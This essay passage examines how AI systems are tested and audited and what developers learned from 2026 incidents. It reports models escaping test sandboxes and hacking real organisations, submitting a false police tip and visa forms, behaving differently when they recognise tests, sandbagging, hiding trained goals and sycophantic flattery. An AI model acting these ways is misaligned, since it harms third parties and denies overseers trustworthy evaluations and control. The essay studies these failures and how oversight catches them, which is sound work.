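The largest set of experiments, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi 2021), is less encouraging. It reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made participants less confident, but also more likely to blame their imagined failures on bad luck, the weather or other things outside their control. Those who ran premortems did no more than the others to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and those predicting a basketball playoff game could do little to affect it. A hospital can act on the failures it imagines, for example by printing its medicine lists,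 but the premortem is useful only if it does so.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. The two therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may make people more candid, but nobody can later check the imagined causes of failure against the real ones without relying on participants' memories, which hindsight bias makes unreliable.

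### Can someone play the part of a critic?

An older way to encourage criticism is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whether or not they believe what they say. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant favoured a low amount and learned that two other people agreed. In some groups, a further person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both cases, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed.

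Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that their earlier comparison suggested a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. They then ran another experiment in which only some participants knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than every version of devil's advocacy, even when participants knew the advocate agreed with the assigned argument. Playing a role seems to weaken an argument even when the speaker believes it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

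Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. The participants were more like real decision makers than students are. However, people who sincerely disagree may also bring different arguments, so this experiment isolates the effect of sincerity less well than Nemeth's does.

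Neither result means that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic. A manager can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but can often find a reviewer who already doubts the plan. Sincerity matters less for a red team, because a successful attack is convincing no matter who carries it out.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Even a successful attack may not change anything if the sponsor of the exercise decides what counts. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, partly in the field and partly in computer simulations. It was meant to test new ways of fighting that relied on speed and superior information. The American side, Blue, faced Red, an unnamed Persian Gulf country whose forces were led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. Micah Zenko tells the story in *Red Team* (2015).

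Van Riper expected Blue to intercept electronic messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. After Blue issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with a barrage of missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, such an attack could have killed about 20,000 people.

The organisers put the ships back and continued the exercise. They later told Red to switch on its radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest. Blue won, and officials said that the exercise had supported their main ideas. In its own final report, released years later, the Command admitted that the organisers had constrained Red so much that the outcome was scripted.

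Restoring the ships was defensible. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the operation, and ending the game on its opening attack would have wasted most of the money. The attack also depended on how the computers modelled missiles and ship defences, so it didn't prove that a real fleet would have sunk. But once the organisers had ensured that Blue would win, Blue's victory was equally likely whether the new ideas were good or bad, so it was no evidence for them. The organisers could have replayed the opening attack with different assumptions to find out how much of it was realistic.

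A fair war game still can't show how likely an outcome is, because another commander might have waited. Its advantage over a premortem is that players face someone else's ideas. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of them.

AI developers have a similar power over many of the tests of their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors work from public information and publicly available products. Developers who allow deeper access can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Readers often can't tell whether a developer has softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place today's best practice at the lowest. Auditors could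 rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

### Why a found flaw counts for more than a clean test

Red-teamers test AI models by trying to make them do things their developers want to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. If they succeed and can repeat the result, the flaw is real, even if their methods were weak. If they find no flaw, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed.

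Suppose someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and a test would catch the flaw with probability d. If the test never gives a false alarm, the chance that the model is flawed despite a clean result is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

| Chance that the test catches the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 0% | 50% |

Running more tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Ten independent tests that each have a 20% chance of catching a flaw would together catch it 89% of the time. But if the flaw is initially 50% likely to exist, and there is a 50% chance that no such test could reveal it if it does, even a thousand clean results could not lower the estimated chance that it exists below 33%.

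Published tests can be much less likely to catch flaws than their results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 defences against attacks on language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, so the low success rates reported earlier were mainly due to weak attacks.

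A serious red-team effort can still miss something, or test a different system from the one people later use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get past them on a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a revised version for about a week, and one of 339 participants found one. The revised filters blocked fewer harmless requests than the originals, which had blocked too many to be practical, so the first test was only weak evidence about the revised version.

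Developers often adjust a model or the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw the findings when those conditions change.

Finding a flaw proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen or how much harm it will do. An attack that takes an expert several days may matter a great deal if it gets an AI model to help with weapons, and hardly at all if it only gets the model to use rude language.

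### When the model can tell that it is a test

In his Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, contrasts AI with cars. A crash test gives a good idea of what will happen in a real crash, and a fault that slips through usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good result in an AI safety test may be less reassuring.

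Training may teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and appeared unusually clean before investigators uncovered his doping. A model may also behave well only while people have power over it, as King Lear's daughters did until he gave them his kingdom. Researchers can't safely test this by giving a model a real opportunity to take control.

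The other reasons concern more advanced systems. Testing today's models may be like testing a medicine only on mice, because today's models lack some of the abilities that would make later ones dangerous. Nobody has experience with systems far more capable than humans, either. The comparison with mice fit better in 2022, when Karnofsky wrote the essay, than it does now, because researchers have since observed models deceiving people in tests and can study how they do it.

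Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and turn on their full emissions controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers could expose this by measuring emissions on real roads, and engineers could examine the software. Karnofsky points out that neither check carries over well to an AI takeover, because there is no safe version of the road test and people still understand little of what happens inside a model.

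Models can now often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) examined whether models could tell which of 1,000 conversations and task records came from tests and which from real use. The best model's score was equivalent to picking out the test from a random pair of one test and one real record 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

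Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found signs that it can. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. The training may have made the model more honest, but part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

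A test can be much less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a test would normally catch a flaw 90% of the time, but a flawed model recognises 80% of such tests and behaves well in those. The test then catches the flaw only 18% of the time. In the earlier example, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 45% instead of 9%. Researchers are trying to make tests more realistic and to look inside models for signs that they recognise a test, but they need a way to check whether these efforts work.

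### Planting flaws for auditors to find

These calculations depend on the chance that a test would catch a flaw, which testers usually don't know. They can estimate it by planting flaws, as Harlan Mills of IBM suggested for software in the 1970s. Suppose engineers secretly add 20 bugs to a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 natural bugs. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found 75% of the natural bugs, so there were about 40, and 10 remain. If natural bugs are only half as easy to find, there were about 80, and 50 remain.

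Marks and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated systems that rate answers during training, even if users would not want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model had also learned to conceal its goal. Four teams of auditors then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing how the model had been trained.

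Three teams could examine the training data and the model's internal workings, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This suggests deeper access helps, which supports giving it to outside auditors. But three successes in three attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%.

An experiment with human auditors takes days, so researchers have begun to automate the work. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an AI agent that investigated the same model many times. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and a system that combined several found it 42% of the time. These rates could be measured only because the goal had been planted. At those rates, a clean report would lower a 50% suspicion of such a goal only to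 47% after one investigation and to 37% after the combined version.

Auditors should also examine some models without planted flaws, to measure how often they raise false alarms. If they report a flaw in 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, and half of all models are flawed, a report is correct only 75% of the time. Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute included sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Giving the models a little extra training usually brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, which made them look suspicious.

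Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and the training they use may leave traces that a natural flaw would not. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, supports this concern. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret loyalty to a country. An automated auditor did better on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it than on models that had learned it from examples. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the auditor. A success rate measured with one auditor and one way of planting flaws may therefore be wrong for others.

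Developers fix most of the natural flaws that their usual tests reveal, so the flaws that remain are disproportionately ones that those tests miss. Planted flaws have not been filtered this way unless researchers discard the ones that ordinary tests catch. People in an auditing game also have good reason to expect a flaw, while a company's testers may have seen dozens of sound models in a row.

The exercise would be more realistic if it used an old model with a flaw that its developer discovered only after release. Auditors who had not heard of the flaw could search for it with the methods available before release. Their success rate would measure more directly how often those methods catch natural flaws that matter, though only flaws that someone eventually noticed.

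## What have AI developers learned from their own incidents and decisions?

Developers discover some flaws in an AI system only after release, or when a test itself goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both investigated such failures themselves and published accounts of the cause, how the problem was found and what the company changed.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

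OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

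The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped cause the problem. A model trained to earn such ratings will probably get them in a trial too. The testers' unease came from a different source, so it deserved more weight than OpenAI gave it. But testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers are uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only an 18% chance of being bad. That might justify a week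 of further tests but not cancelling the update.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could act this quickly because a huge number of people were using the model, their complaints were easy to see, and the company still had the old version.

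OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when its metrics were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce small updates. The programmer Willison (2025) criticised the company's first explanation as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Anyone can test whether later versions of ChatGPT flatter their users. The promise about blocking releases was more important, but outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether OpenAI has ever delayed a release because its testers were uneasy.

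The cause of the flattery is also uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". Unlike air accident investigators, AI developers can repeat the process that led to a failure and change one part of it. OpenAI could have trained the model again without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery went away, but it did not report such an experiment.

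### Attacks on real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with its own AI models.

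OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which they had. The models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests run between April and July. One company's report of its own failure thus helped another company find its own, which is the aim of near-miss reporting in aviation. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

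The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and raised the total from three cases to four. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Neither rate is much use as a measure of risk. A more useful one would be how often Claude attacked real systems in tests that asked it to hack something and had accidentally left it connected to the internet.

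All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the access was real. To check whether this error explained the incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Correcting the misunderstanding would therefore probably not have been enough to stop it.

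This is better evidence about a cause than OpenAI had offered, because Anthropic changed one thing and observed the result. It is still only one transcript, and a model that is often given artificial tests might have taken the edited version for another test. Anthropic concluded that Claude's behaviour was misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could study it.

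Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another remedy, a program that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The false police tip

As Anthropic widened its search, it found less serious cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits.

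The best-documented case happened on 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form for tips. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact details blank.

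The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and then found it in the site's records. Fortune also quotes a police statement that technology companies must take the steps needed to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

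The 81 days include the time taken to find the transcript and the time taken to tell the police. Anthropic's review began in July but focused first on hacking tests, then on other incidents that might be equally severe. That order was sensible, but it left minor incidents until last. Better monitoring could shorten the search, but once a company has found a false tip about a murder, reporting it takes only a phone call.

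Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This seems to explain the police tip less well, because nothing had blocked the model. Whoever designed the task had told it to act on randomly chosen live pages, so it was likely to submit something harmful eventually. Persistence better explains a case reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), in which Claude agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications after practice websites failed to load. They did this in May and again in August, so any changes Anthropic made after the first occasion did not prevent the second.

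Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that new monitoring tools work. This should prevent similar incidents in testing, but it makes the tests less like real use, in which customers let Claude browse the web and fill in forms. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in its report (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). If engineers had those cases in mind when they built the tools, this is weak evidence that the tools will catch a new kind of misbehaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the tools also caught new cases invented by another team.

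Rijo also points out that Anthropic didn't report how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the problem is rare or becomes rarer after the changes. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations affected, partly at their request, so few of the cases can be confirmed independently. The police tip is an exception because the police found their own record of it.

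These stand-alone reports fill a gap between Anthropic's general risk reports, which come out every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August edition covered events only up to 15 July. An incident just after that date might not have appeared in a general report for six or seven months.

### Who notices an incident

Two cases show how much can depend on people outside the company that made the model. Hugging Face noticed an attack that OpenAI's monitoring should have caught, but the Philadelphia police did not know they had received a false tip.

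*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of failures in cloud services that run generative AI. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, leaving 61.7% reported by automated monitors. The monitors' figure overstates how much they catch, because the study could count only incidents that a person or monitor had detected. If both had missed a fifth of all incidents, the monitors' share would be about 49%. Cloud service faults also differ from model misbehavior, because a service that stops working annoys its customers at once, while a model's false tip that lands in a spam folder may bother no one.

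Other industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI. Evidence about one incident may also be split between the developer, a cloud provider and the business that built a product on the model, so each sees only part of what happened.

Two public collections try to bring cases together. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, searches reputable news media. AI writes its summaries, including the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Both collections depend on someone making an incident public, so neither could easily have included the police tip before October.

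Neither collection is a good basis for calculating how often AI fails, because news coverage varies and there is no agreed way to count incidents. The 20 visa applications could count as one incident, two or 20. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate test runs, which could count as one incident or four. A collection can still show that a type of failure has happened before, which is often what a developer most needs to know.

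### What developers must report

The table compares the two voluntary collections with three laws.

| System | What counts | Near misses | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Included | None | Voluntary |
| OECD monitor | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Outside the definition of an incident, though the monitor also labels "hazards" | None | Gathers news reports |
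| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | Excluded | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Original start date was August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Only some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
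| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | The same as California | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, in many cases until December 2027, which would delay the reporting duty in practice. Article 55 of the Act matters more for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

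California's four kinds of incident are theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts even if nobody has been hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

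On a plain reading, the incidents Anthropic described would not meet this definition, because they injured nobody and Anthropic says Claude did not try to conceal its actions in the hacking cases. Some of the most informative AI failures of 2026 therefore seem to have become public because companies chose to publish them, or because an affected company noticed, rather than because Californian law required it. Cross reports that a White House task force has since told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately, which would cover much more than any of these laws.

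Legislators have a reason to keep the definition narrow, because a serious report could get lost among the millions that companies would send officials if every odd action counted. New York's legislators had earlier considered thresholds as high as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but nobody could learn much from reports that began only after a disaster of that size. A two-tier system might work better, with urgent reports for serious harm and periodic summaries of near misses that include the number of runs examined.

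The deadlines also generally start when a developer discovers the incident, so they leave out discovery, the slowest step. A company that took 70 days to find a transcript and 10 to report it would meet a 15-day limit, which gives companies little reason to search hard. Requiring them to look for incidents, for example by reviewing a random sample of transcripts each month, would shorten the delay more than a stricter deadline would.

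### Why companies and their staff keep quiet

A company that searches hard for incidents can look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year, finds half of them and publishes all 50. Its competitor has 200, finds a tenth and publishes all 20. The first company appears more than twice as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents. Customers and investors can compare the two fairly only if both also publish how they searched.

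Lawyers have a reason to advise against a frank incident report, since someone harmed by the model could use the report in court. In aviation, official accident reports are kept out of lawsuits for damages, which reduces this problem. AI has no general equivalent. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid with officials but also keeps the details from other developers. The state is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but these will help only if they include enough detail for another company to recognise the same fault in its own systems.

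Bad news may also fail to reach the people who make decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with earlier technological disasters and finds familiar hazards, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news". In the 1980s, a hospital radiation machine called the Therac-25 injured and killed patients while people who trusted its design discounted the reports. For the 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a system's good record on a military tanker was enough, although the system worked differently on the new aircraft. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is an existential risk and think it distracts from problems like these. But people who take that risk seriously have at least as much reason to worry about an organisation that doesn't want bad news.

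Employees may also fear for their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

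A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell an outside evaluator. A description of a security weakness could help an attacker, and test results may reveal commercial secrets. But an evaluator that hears only what managers have approved cannot provide much of a check on them. An independent reviewer of this case would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke it. Evidence that colleagues had shared similar material for business reasons and kept their jobs would support the researchers' account, while evidence that the three had ignored a clear warning would support OpenAI's.

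The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up whichever account is right, because most of them don't know the details and must guess what is safe to say. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn government authorities or responsible people inside their company about catastrophic risks. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among the people they can safely tell.

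### Should safety-minded people build frontier AI?

The day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Many people in these companies took their jobs because they worry about AI. Whether they have made AI safer or more dangerous is one of the most important strategic questions in the field, but nobody can compare what happened with a world in which Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, or in which no safety researcher had joined either company.

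People who defend taking part in AI development usually start by claiming that someone will build powerful AI anyway. If so, it may be better for some of the leading developers to care about safety, which is how Anthropic has long justified its existence. Researchers at these companies can study the newest models before release and examine their inner workings, which most outsiders cannot do. Some important findings have depended on this access, such as when Anthropic edited a transcript and reran Claude Mythos 5. Insiders can also object to a release or later tell the public what they saw.

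People who favour leaving reply that even a talented researcher's safety work helps a company compete, because a more reliable model is a better product. A respected safety team may reassure politicians and customers more than it should. It may also have little power. OpenAI released GPT-4o even though its testers were uneasy about it, and they were right to be. Staff who depend on a company for their income and friendships may gradually accept risks they would once have refused. If they left, they could work for regulators, universities or independent evaluators. Bengio can offer an alternative at LawZero, a non-profit he founded that tries to design safer AI, though he also has an interest in attracting researchers to it.

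An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that without a safety-focused company, the first developer to build superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The safety-focused company would lower this to 5% if it got there first, but by joining the race it makes its competitors hurry, which raises their risk to 12%. If its chance of being first is s, the overall risk is

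5% × s + 12% × (1 − s)

The overall risk is below 10% only if the company's chance of being first is more than about 29%. If competition raised the others' risk to 15%, that threshold would be 50%. This calculation leaves out any good influence the company has on its competitors, which would strengthen the case for taking part. If that influence lowered the competitors' risk by more than the added competition raised it, taking part would reduce the overall risk even if the company had no chance of being first.

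Outsiders can find evidence about some of these quantities. They could compare how careful companies are by running the same tests on each company's models, and by checking whether each company keeps its promises, such as commitments to pause, when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic's voluntary reports count in its favour, but OpenAI has published its failures too.

It is harder to measure how much one company makes the others hurry. *Time* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. The episode supports the claim that one company's restraint achieves little. But it was a single launch, and it is weaker evidence about the years since, in which Anthropic has often had one of the strongest models. Internal documents showing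 why competitors brought a release forward would be more direct evidence.

Good practices spread between companies. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. But governments and outside researchers were asking for such policies at the same time, so the two companies might have adopted them without Anthropic's example. In the clearest case from 2026, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests, so a company can have a good influence on its competitors even if it wasn't founded for the sake of safety.

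The question is easier to answer for one person than for a whole company. A researcher can ask who would otherwise do the job, and what difference the last year of work made. A safety team could privately record each release it tried to change, what it asked for and what happened, which would at least show how often managers listened. Comparing companies before and after safety staff resign would be less informative, because people often resign when things are already getting worse.

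Researchers who stay could also write down now what would make them leave, such as a dangerous release over the safety team's objections, and give the list to someone outside the company. This would make it harder for them to excuse each new disappointment, though they still would not know what would have happened without them.

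## Does humanity get only one try at aligning superintelligent AI?

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic could edit a transcript and run Claude again to see what changed. Few fields allow this much repetition. Researchers can copy a model, rerun it thousands of times from the same starting point, change one stage of its training and compare the results, which nobody can do with a war or a reactor accident.

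Researchers can't rehearse the first use of an AI system that could overpower humanity. A test that gives the system no real chance of taking control leaves out the condition that matters most, but including that chance exposes humanity to the danger the test was meant to rehearse. Most people on both sides of the debate accept this and agree that experiments on weaker systems teach something, but they disagree about whether those experiments teach enough.

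### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known case that alignment has to work the first time comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He made it in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* and defended it again in 2026, when he suggested calling the problem "irretrievability" because people kept misunderstanding the phrase "one shot". The argument runs roughly as follows:

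1. Someone will eventually build AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If that AI has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct it and try again.
3. Developers therefore have to work out their safety methods on weaker AI.
4. So much changes between the weaker AI and the stronger that many of these methods will probably fail.
5. Nobody understands AI well enough to predict which methods will fail and fix them beforehand.

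Yudkowsky concludes that the first attempt will almost certainly end in disaster if developers carry on as they are. Someone could agree that there is only one try and still expect it to succeed. His pessimism also depends on his beliefs that a lot will change and that people understand very little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experiments are useful. His *AGI Ruin* says that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from less powerful systems, and that people could probably solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries.

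He expects a large change partly because, as Karnofsky also warned, an AI may behave well only while it is too weak to win a conflict with humans. In 2026 Yudkowsky compared testing such an AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A more capable AI also has more options, including some its developers haven't thought of.

*AGI Ruin* also argues that an AI needs a fair amount of intelligence to hide its goals from its developers. If we know nothing else and guess that this deception comes in the middle of the order in which alignment problems appear, about half of them will appear only after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but researchers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the right form, and find a solution that still works on stronger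 AI. If there are ten problems, any of which would be fatal, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of managing all this for each, they have only about a 35% chance of managing it for all ten.

### Two spacecraft and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's 2026 defence uses three historical failures, each meant to answer a common reason for optimism.

He uses the Viking 1 probe to answer people who expect to correct a misaligned AI after release. NASA landed the probe on Mars in 1976 and could update its software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, a plan to retrain or shut down a misbehaving AI fails if the AI can prevent it. One reader objected that more careful testing on Earth could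 have caught the faulty update. That is probably true, but the engineers would still have needed to get the update right before sending it.

The loss of Mars Observer illustrates the limits of testing and theory. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the voyage, and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry and had flown earlier probes, but its tests had not reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky points out that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

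Many small tries can add up to a single large one, as they did with the Maginot Line, the border fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German attack long enough for them to bring up troops. In May 1940 German forces crossed the forest faster than that, and France fell within six weeks. French soldiers fought many battles, and German units crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to learn from the first attacks and rebuild its defences. The First World War had also made French generals confident in ideas that no longer worked.

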